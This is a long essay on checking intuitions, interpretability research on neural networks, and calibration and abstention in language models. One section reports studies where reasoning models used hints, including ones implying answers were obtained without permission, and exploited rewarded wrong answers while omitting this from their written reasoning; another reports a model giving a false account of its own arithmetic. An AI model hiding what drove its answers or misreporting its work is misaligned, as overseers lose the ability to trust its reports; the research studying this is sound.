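The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1998 that checking an intuition makes it redundant. His argument is about philosophy, but it sounds as if it applies to any intuition:

1. We should trust an intuition only if we have checked it against some independent method.
2. If we have such a method, we can use it to get the answer, and don't need the intuition.
3. If we don't have one, we can't check the intuition and shouldn't trust it.
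4. So every intuition is either unnecessary or untrustworthy.

The second step fails when the independent method is slow or expensive. A hatchery can learn a chick's sex by waiting a month for its comb to grow, but by then it has fed all the males. Instead, it could rear 100 chicks chosen at random from those a new worker has sorted. If she was right about all 100, the hatchery has reason to rely on her for thousands more without checking them. It can be fairly confident that she makes mistakes with fewer than 3% of them, because someone with a 3% error rate would sort 100 chicks without a mistake only about 5% of the time.

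In *On hiding the source of knowledge*, the blogger jessicata (2020) similarly describes applying mathematical intuition widely and confirming it "with only spot checks" rather than rigorous proof. One reader, gjm, replied with the example of someone who meditates and becomes convinced that she can sense the level of cortisol, a stress hormone, in her blood. At that stage she doesn't know that she can. But if her written estimates repeatedly match blood tests, she can start to rely on the sense when she has no test. gjm adds that her sense might still be wrong in some systematic way that she hadn't tested.

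Sampling therefore works only if the sample resembles the cases that nobody checks. If the meditator compared her estimates with blood tests only while sitting quietly, she has learned little about what she can sense during an argument. The hatchery worker shouldn't know which chicks will be checked, or she may take more care with those.

Elizabeth, who blogs about testing a few claims from a book before trusting the rest, complains that a claim without stated reasons gives a critic nothing specific to dispute. If someone says he believes Y because of X, she can dispute X, but otherwise she has to imagine and answer every reason he might have. Her complaint is fair for a single claim, but when someone makes many claims of the same kind, a critic can count how many turn out to be true without knowing the reasons.

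Cummins could accept all this. He discusses Galileo, whose critics doubted what he saw through his telescope. Galileo could point it at distant objects on Earth and let people check what it showed, which gave some support to what it showed in the sky. Cummins objects that philosophers have no comparable way to check their intuitions.

### Philosophical intuitions and Weinberg's criteria

Suppose a woman looks at a clock that shows three o'clock, and it is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Most philosophers say that she doesn't know what time it is, and they use judgements like this to test theories of knowledge. We can't check these judgements with an instrument or against a set of cases whose correct answers are already known.

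Jonathan Weinberg, in a 2007 article, agreed that this is a problem but thought that Cummins demanded too much. We couldn't fully check our eyesight or memory either without relying on our senses and memory to do it. Nor is it enough to say that intuition is fallible, because every source of evidence is. Weinberg asks whether we have some way to detect and correct a source's errors. If we do, he calls the source hopeful. He gives four things that can make it so, and eyesight has them all:

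- **Corroboration from outside.** Other sources agree with it. We can touch the cup that we see.
- **Internal coherence.** Its results agree with one another. The cup looks much the same on a second look, and to other people.
- **Detectable margins.** We can tell when it is near its limits. We know not to trust our eyes much in the dark.
- **Theoretical illumination.** We understand how it works well enough to know when it will mislead us. Optics explains why a straight stick looks bent in water.

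Weinberg thinks intuitions about strange imaginary cases do badly on these criteria. Experimental philosophers have tried to find out how badly by surveying people about such cases. In 2001 Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich asked American students about Bob, who thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has had a Buick for years. But someone has stolen the Buick, and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. About three-quarters of the students with a Western background said that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car, while most of those with an East Asian background said that he knows it.

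If intuitions about knowledge depend on where someone's family comes from, they lack an important kind of coherence. But the study had only 23 East Asian students, and later researchers repeatedly failed to find the difference. In 2017 Edouard Machery and colleagues reported that most people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States gave the philosophers' usual answer to similar cases. Joshua Knobe, another experimental philosopher, reviewed the later research and concluded that such intuitions are surprisingly stable across groups.

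The order of the questions is a more persistent worry. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg asked students whether a man knows that it is 71 degrees. A rock fell on his head and changed his brain, so he is now always right about the temperature, but he has no idea that he has this ability. Students were more likely to say that he knows if they had just read about someone who clearly didn't know something, and less likely if they had just read about someone who clearly did. The man's situation was the same each time, so the order should not have mattered.

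Jennifer Wright found the same effect in 2010, but judgements about clear cases stayed stable whatever the order, and people were less confident about the cases where their judgements shifted. This is encouraging because it looks like one of Weinberg's detectable margins, although it shows only that confidence goes with stability. A stable answer may still be wrong, as it was when people agreed for years that heavy objects fall faster.

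Some philosophers reply that training makes their intuitions better than those of students. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this with moral dilemmas and found that the order of the dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain this. Philosophers get plenty of practice, but most of their feedback comes from other philosophers, so they would mistake an error they all shared for skill.

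Timothy Williamson has a better defence. He argues that philosophers judge imaginary cases with the same abilities everyone uses in ordinary life, not with a special faculty of intuition. Ordinary life tests some of these judgements. If I think a friend knows the way to the station and he gets us lost, I learn something about when to credit people with knowledge. So we have some reason to trust judgements about familiar situations, and the stopped clock is fairly close to those. The case of the man with the rock is much less familiar. We can also argue about the clock without appealing to how the case strikes us, by pointing out that the woman would have been wrong if she had looked a minute later. But someone then has to judge whether this matters to knowledge, so we still need intuition, though less of it.

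### When doubt costs too much

A doubtful intuition can still be worth acting on, and waiting can do harm. If the firefighter in the burning house had waited until he knew why he was uneasy, his crew would have been standing on the floor when it collapsed.

Suppose that the nurse, embarrassed by her false alarms, decides to speak up only when she is very sure. She now reports 50% of infected babies and 2% of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 babies, she raises about 30 alarms, and 10 of them are right. That is about a third, up from 14%, and the hospital runs about 84 fewer cheap tests. But she now misses ten infected babies instead of four.

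Her colleagues could make the same mistake about her alarms. Even if nothing has changed and 14% of her alarms are right, any three in a row have a 64% chance of all being false. A doctor who stopped listening after three false alarms would miss the evidence that could have changed his mind. Hogarth and colleagues describe a similar pattern, the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid something after one bad experience with it and so never learn that it is usually harmless.

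An argument among jessicata's readers shows how hard it is to live by the doubts people profess. A reader called quanticle claimed to have no confidence at all in the intuition that he would not be hit by a car when crossing the road, and said this was why he looked both ways. jessicata replied that anyone who put the risk at more than 1% would avoid roads far more than people do. At that risk, someone who crossed four roads a day should expect to be hit about once a month. quanticle is right to look both ways, but he can do so and still be very confident of getting across, because looking takes almost no effort and a mistake could kill him.

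How thoroughly to check an intuition therefore depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how much effort the check would take. When a team has time, Kahneman and Klein recommend Klein's "premortem", in which the members imagine that their plan has already ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. This brings out objections that people may keep to themselves once the group has committed to a plan. It also gives them specific reasons for doubt, which are more useful than a general feeling that something might go wrong.

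Kulveit advises people who can't give reasons for a judgement to say what experience trained it. But a short description such as "I played at the national level" leaves out much of what Hogarth would want to know. A nurse could say that she has looked after about 60 infected babies, usually hears the test results within two days, and never hears about babies who move to another hospital. A doctor can use those details to decide how much to trust her judgement without understanding what she saw.

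She should also say how the present case differs from the ones she learned from. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding around its steel supports. The firefighters may have decades of experience and excellent records, but hardly any will have seen a fire like that. An officer who says "most of my fires were in houses" gives his crew good reason to doubt his sense that the building will stand.

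## Can the pattern recognition inside an AI system be put into words?

A neural network's weights are completely formal, but a person reading a printout of them would find no reasons to assess. Doing the arithmetic by hand wouldn't help either. A language model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, does roughly a billion multiplications to produce one word. Someone who did one multiplication a second without sleeping would get the right word after about 32 years, but still wouldn't know why it was right.

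### Finding units that people can name

To explain why a model produced a word, researchers need units that a person can name, and few enough of them to follow. They also need evidence that these units affect the output.

Most of a network's individual units respond to a jumble of unrelated things, which makes them hard to put into words. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well words could describe 307,200 units in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 passages that activated a unit and had it write a short description of what the unit responded to. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the unit's activity in other passages. Only about 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or more, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match.

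One likely reason is that networks store more concepts than they have units, by using a pattern across many units for each concept. This table shows how two units could store three concepts:

| Concept | Unit A | Unit B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bread | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit A has no sensible name, because it goes up for cats and down for both cars and bread. But anyone with the table can work out which concept is present by multiplying each unit's activity by that unit's number in a concept's row and adding the results. If the two units' activities are −0.5 and 0.87, the score is about 1 for "car" and −0.5 for each of the others. This works only if few concepts are present at once. If all three are present, the numbers cancel out and both units show zero.

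Nobody supplies the table for a real network, so researchers train a second program to rebuild the network's activity from a large stock of patterns, using only a few at a time. They then look at what activates each pattern, or "feature", and try to name it. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they turned the feature up to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This showed that the feature affects what the model writes.

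Explanations without such a check can mislead. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the computer scientist Been Kim describes how researchers spent years explaining image classifiers with maps that highlighted the pixels that seemed to matter most. In 2018, she and her colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which made its answers meaningless, yet the maps looked virtually the same. A map that doesn't change when the network stops working can't explain the network's answers.

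### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Kim also worked on a project with a much clearer test of success. AlphaZero, one of AlphaGo's successors, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

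They started with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, from different stages of its training, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it had considered and rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the choice, and searched for a pattern v that satisfied

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step. Here z is the network's activity, and the dot stands for multiplying and adding as in the cat example. Many patterns may pass this test, so the procedure favoured those that involved few units. If a plan worked by preventing something, the inequality went the other way.

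Most of the patterns were useless to anyone else, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. They then checked whether it improved on others that it had not seen. This step removed 97.6% of the patterns.
- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining pattern from the network's activity on grandmasters' games, and again from its activity on AlphaZero's own games. They kept only those that AlphaZero's games always rebuilt better, which removed another 27.1%.

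Fewer than 2 in 100 patterns passed both filters. The novelty test is indirect, though, because grandmasters may know about a concept even if it rarely appears in their games.

The researchers then recruited four of the world's best players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the lines AlphaZero would have played in the same positions. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

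| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did worse on two and stayed the same on three. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since there were only four players. They admit that the players may just have learned to look for strange moves. The experiment with the early version of AlphaZero had a good check on this sort of problem. The researchers trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. The grandmaster study had no such comparison. If other players of similar strength had studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before solving the same final puzzles, we would have a better idea of how much the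 specific concepts helped.

The players learned only from examples. Nobody told them what the concepts were, or even which puzzles belonged together, and the method doesn't produce a written description. Chick sexers learned in much the same way. Biederman and Shiffrar later wrote a single-sheet description of the difference between male and female chicks, but nobody has yet written one for AlphaZero's concepts.

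People could put parts of these patterns into words, however. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, to a square where a black pawn could attack it, with the idea of then retreating to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so the detour is not the waste of time it appears to be. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. When the grandmaster saw AlphaZero's line, he called the bishop move "clever" and explained that it provoked the pawn.

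It was harder to say what this puzzle had in common with others for the same concept. In one of them, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare to push a pawn that shelters its own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That could describe many plans that strong players already know, and the researchers warn that their descriptions may leave a lot out. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards, so he may have learned something that their description doesn't contain.

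### How a model adds 36 and 59

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can answer questions about what it did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared what a model did with its own description of what it did. They built a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features replaced some of the original units, traced how the features affected one another, and checked the results by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

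The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One used rough sizes, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a total ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it gives the right answer, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. The model probably learned to add by getting sums right, and to explain addition from people's explanations. Its account was a rationalisation, like the reasons the shoppers gave for choosing a pair of stockings.

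The model's account was wrong, but the calculation could be put into words, because Lindsey and colleagues described it in a few sentences. They also found the model using the last-digit route when nobody had asked for a sum. In a reference to a scientific journal that first appeared in 1960, the model had to supply the year of volume 36. The correct year is 1995, or 1959 + 36, and the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 became active. An interviewer asking the model about its arithmetic would probably not have thought to ask about journals.

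### Models that don't mention a hint

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might seem a better guide than an explanation given afterwards. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their method resembles the experiments with stockings and job applicants:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
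2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to another answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is D.
3. If the model switches to D, check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Some hints were more troubling than a professor's opinion, such as a message implying that the model had obtained the answer without permission. Claude mentioned using this kind of hint 41% of the time, and R1 19%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. Both models also mentioned the hints less often on harder questions.

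Training a model to get more answers right made it mention hints more often at first, presumably because careful reasoning became more useful. But the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks that rewarded a wrong answer if it matched a hint. The models learned to exploit this almost every time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

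These hints were easy to use, since a model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down. Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with hints that the models had to work out in several steps, and their written reasoning nearly always showed them doing so. We may therefore learn a lot from written reasoning about a difficult calculation that the model needs to write down, but much less about a simple influence on its answer. The models in both studies are at least a year old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

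### Planting a thought

To test whether a model can report its internal states, researchers need to know what those states are. Lindsey solved this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by creating the states himself. To get a pattern for shouting, for example, he recorded a model's activity while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity for the same text in ordinary type. He added this pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation, told the model that he might have planted a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

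Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, detected the planted thought and correctly named it about 20% of the time with the most effective settings. It almost never reported a planted thought when none had been planted. In successful cases, the model mentioned the thought before writing anything that would have given it away, so it can't have inferred it from its own text.

Another experiment resembles the trick with the swapped photographs. Lindsey put an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually apologised and called it an accident. But if he also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity earlier in the conversation, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. This suggests that the model's answer depended on its earlier internal activity as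 well as on the text. It also shows that the same reply can contain both a real report and a rationalisation.

Ely Hahami and colleagues (2025) repeated the planted-thought test on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also got about 20%. But the model did badly when they changed the question slightly, for example by asking it to pick the planted concept from a list. It was much better at judging how strongly they had planted a thought. Because the model's ability to identify planted thoughts depends so much on how the question is asked, it is not yet much use for finding out why a model gave a particular answer.

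### Words that a model is ready to use

Models might report some internal states and not others because only some are in a form that can lead to words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such states in several Claude models. They call a representation verbalizable if it makes the model ready to produce a particular word, even if the occasion to use that word never arises.

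Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to the activity in one of the network's layers would alter the model's output, both immediately and later in the text, and averaged these effects over 1,000 varied prompts. In a question about legs, for example, activity that represents a spider may make the model more likely to write "eight", but in most other contexts it won't. They aimed to keep only the general tendency to produce the word "spider".

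This gave them a pattern v for each word in the model's vocabulary. They could then score every word at any point in the text, roughly as

score for a word = v · h

where h is the activity in that layer. The highest-scoring words show what the model is ready to talk about. Gurnee and colleagues named the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of such effects.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed a similar unstated step, swapping the patterns produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

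The lens can also show several steps in order. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 came to the top first, then 42 in a later layer and 49 near the end. These are the numbers a person would write down. But the lens didn't show how the model added 4 and 17, and it may have used something like the two routes for 36 and 59. Similarly, people who multiply in their heads may be able to report each intermediate result but not explain how they knew that 7 times 8 is 56.

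Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the planted-thought test with their word patterns, and the model named the planted word in most trials. They then took fuller patterns for various concepts and split each into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The verbalizable part made up only about 6% or 7% of the pattern, but it produced nearly as many correct reports as the word patterns did. The remainder produced few correct reports, even when the researchers planted it several times more strongly.

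### What the model can use but not report

Most of the activity lies outside the part that can be put into words. Gurnee and colleagues typically found about 25 word patterns active at a time, which together never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity.

In one of their experiments, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. So the model's other activity let it write in the right language while it named the wrong one, which is close to what we mean by tacit knowledge in people.

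Another experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its own lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared among the verbalizable words. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear and the model answered 46. They then swapped the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The answer changed to 65, but the same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

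Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can bring information into a form it can put into words when a question requires it. Similarly, the nurses remembered more signs when interviewers asked about particular babies. But the number in the model's answer is separate from the one that controls its line breaks, since the researchers could change one without affecting the other. The model can therefore state the width of a line correctly without reporting the process it uses to break lines.

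The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest word patterns at each point, across a range of layers. The model could still classify the mood of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, probably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally. This fits METR's finding that written reasoning is most informative when a model needs it.

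The word "workspace" in the study's title comes from a theory of human consciousness, in which we become aware of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, published a commentary on the study, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their questions led Anthropic's researchers to revise the work in progress. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which explains the method and tries a small example on an openly available model, concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has experiences. A model's ability to report some of its states is relevant to whether its pattern recognition can be put into words, whether or not it has experiences.

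### How much can researchers explain?

Several partial measures suggest that most of a model's behaviour remains unexplained, though no single figure shows how much researchers can explain. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, it could take a person several hours to make sense of the result. Their published examples, including the one about addition, are successes, so they don't represent a typical attempt.

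In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much a set of 16 million features left out of GPT-4's internal activity. When they replaced part of that activity with a version rebuilt from the features alone, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Such a model is still capable, but the features didn't capture whatever accounted for the lost performance. Many of the features also had no clear meaning, so even less of the activity could be put into words.

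The 10% limit that Gurnee and colleagues found applies to the model's activity. A small part of that activity can have a large effect on an answer, as the swap from "spider" to "ant" shows, so we can't conclude that verbalizable words explain 10% of what the model does. Their method also misses some things that people could describe. It works only with tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate items. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" but doesn't show how they are related. The lists are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers, and researchers sometimes can't make sense of them even in later layers.

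Better methods may fill some of these gaps, but Kim thinks part of the difficulty is that people lack some of the concepts machines have. She imagines two overlapping circles, one for human concepts and one for machine concepts. Researchers have mostly tried to describe machines with human concepts, and she argues that this will fail for concepts that only machines have. She compares these to *jeong*, a Korean word for a feeling somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. She says an outsider would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it fully.

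The comparison supports her, but it also shows that a concept with no English word can still be described. Kim conveys something of *jeong* in a few sentences, and English speakers could borrow the word. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that a truly new chess concept may need a new name. To learn the concept, people would also need examples, and enough knowledge of chess to see what the examples have in common. The grandmasters had spent most of their lives acquiring that knowledge. Kim, who helped to find the concepts, says that she spent hours, "if not days", trying to understand one of them.

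## How can an AI system be built to express doubt about its own judgements?

People who cannot tell why a network gave its answers could still use them more safely if each one came with a reliable estimate of how likely it was to be right. A doctor could act on the confident answers and check the doubtful ones herself. Most networks already produce numbers that look like such estimates, but it is hard to make those numbers match how often the network is right and to keep them accurate on unfamiliar cases.

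### Measuring a model's calibration

Researchers test a model's calibration much as they test a weather forecaster's. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It is 90% confident in 100 of its answers, and 70 of those are right. It is 60% confident in the other 100, and 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the average gap, known as the calibration error, is 12.5 points. With real data, researchers group answers by confidence into bands, such as 80% to 90%, and weight each band's gap by the number of answers in it.

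On a multiple-choice question, a language model gives each letter a probability, which researchers can read directly. This works less well for answers in ordinary prose, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Researchers can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or show it its own answer and read the probability it gives to "correct". These methods can give different results for the same answer.

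A model's calibration depends partly on how it was trained. Language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and the penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose a phrase is followed by one word 60% of the time and by another 40% of the time. A model that gives the first word 80% and the second 20% has an average penalty of 0.78, while a model that gives them 60% and 40% has an average penalty of 0.67. Training therefore moves the probabilities towards the true frequencies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general version of this argument. It also reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this first stage of training but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards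 a model for good answers.

A simple example suggests why. Suppose a model is 60% sure of A and 40% sure of B, and both figures are accurate. If it picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, it will be right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. If it always picks A, it will be right in 60% of cases. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the model's probability for A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

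Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar effect in four families of small, openly available models. Their developers had given them preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kind of answer that someone comparing two would choose. This raised the models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 percentage points and left their accuracy almost unchanged. Moon easily corrected the overconfidence by rescaling each model's probabilities with a single number chosen from labelled examples, which returned the calibration error to about its level before the preference training. The models' confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

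As with weather forecasts, good calibration isn't enough to make a model useful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model is perfectly calibrated if it always gives a wrong answer and always reports 0% confidence. It would often be better for such a model to say "I don't know".

### Why exam-style scoring rewards guessing

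In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Some hallucinations would occur even if the training text contained no errors. A model can learn spelling from recurring patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

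Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of a birthday has an expected score of 0.1 points if it guesses and zero if it admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for a fairly helpful answer containing factual errors.

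They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

If only right answers count, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini scored lower in the table because it left more questions unanswered, not because it had less knowledge.

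Developers use such scores to decide which methods and models to keep, so the tests can encourage guessing even if nobody trains a model on the questions. The comparison shows that this incentive exists, but not how many hallucinations would disappear if the scoring changed.

### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how much a wrong answer costs. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can expect to score

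c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 90%, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so it should answer. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at about 67%.)

Exams have long used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues' new proposal is to state the penalty in the question itself, so that the same model can guess in a quiz and hold back when an error would do harm. Someone still has to choose t for each use. It should be higher for a question about how much weight a lift can carry, where a wrong guess could kill someone, than for one about an acronym, where a wrong guess wastes a few minutes.

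The rule also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model answers whenever it is 90% confident, but only 70% of those answers are right. Its confidence implies an average gain of 0.6 points per answer, but it actually loses an average of 0.2 points (0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2).

Some public tests already penalise errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs one called AA-Omniscience with 6,000 questions. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. A drop between the two versions therefore doesn't mean a model has become worse at recognising what it doesn't know.

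### Do models follow the rule?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Their developers have since released newer models, which may do better.

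As a simple check, the researchers had the model answer each question twice and judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the researchers replaced the answer with "I don't know". On SimpleQA without a stated penalty, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

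Moon found that smaller models hardly responded to the threshold. He tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion weights. With the threshold at 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When he added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", this rose to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should raise it. The models were responding to the wording, so their high abstention rate is not evidence that they had compared their confidence with the threshold.

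The models might have failed only because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by showing them one of their own answers, the probability that it was correct and the threshold. They then only had to compare two numbers, yet changing the threshold still made little difference to their choices. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test, but their abstention rate on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 points when the threshold went from 50% to 90%.

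Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. Training on four thresholds corrected this order. However, both versions almost always abstained at 75% until Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, after which they answered about 93%, so what they had learned depended heavily on the prompt's exact wording. The original training worked better on a different model, so the failure may be specific to OLMo 3.

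### The cost of abstaining too often

A model can avoid every error by refusing every question, so an abstention rate means little unless we also know how many of the refused questions the model would have got right. The SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini allow a rough estimate. When it was free to abstain, it gave about 6 fewer right answers per 100 questions than when it had to guess, and about 56 fewer wrong ones. Abstaining was therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good, as it does in most uses.

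Moon's models abstained far more often. With the line about "I abstain" and a threshold of 50%, they answered only 7% of the questions. He compared this with a separate program that took the model's confidence in each answer, corrected it using labelled examples, and let the answer through only if the corrected figure was above the threshold. The program let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. Under the rule's own scoring, it earned more than three times as many points as the models did when they decided for themselves whether to abstain. The program also can't make OLMo 3's mistake, because raising the threshold can never let more answers through.

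A system that expresses doubt too often can also make people careless. If a hospital's program passes nine in ten scans back to the radiologists, it saves them little work, and they may stop giving those scans special attention.

### Conformal prediction

A system that can only answer or abstain may hide something useful. A doctor would rather hear that a patient has one of two illnesses than hear nothing. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed over several decades, turns a network's scores into a list of possible answers. To make lists that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, an engineer can do this:

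1. Set aside 99 cases with known answers that the network did not learn from.
2. For each case, calculate 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the correct answer surprised the network.
3. Put the 99 scores in order and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and return all those that score 0.8 or less. These are the answers to which the network gives at least 20%.

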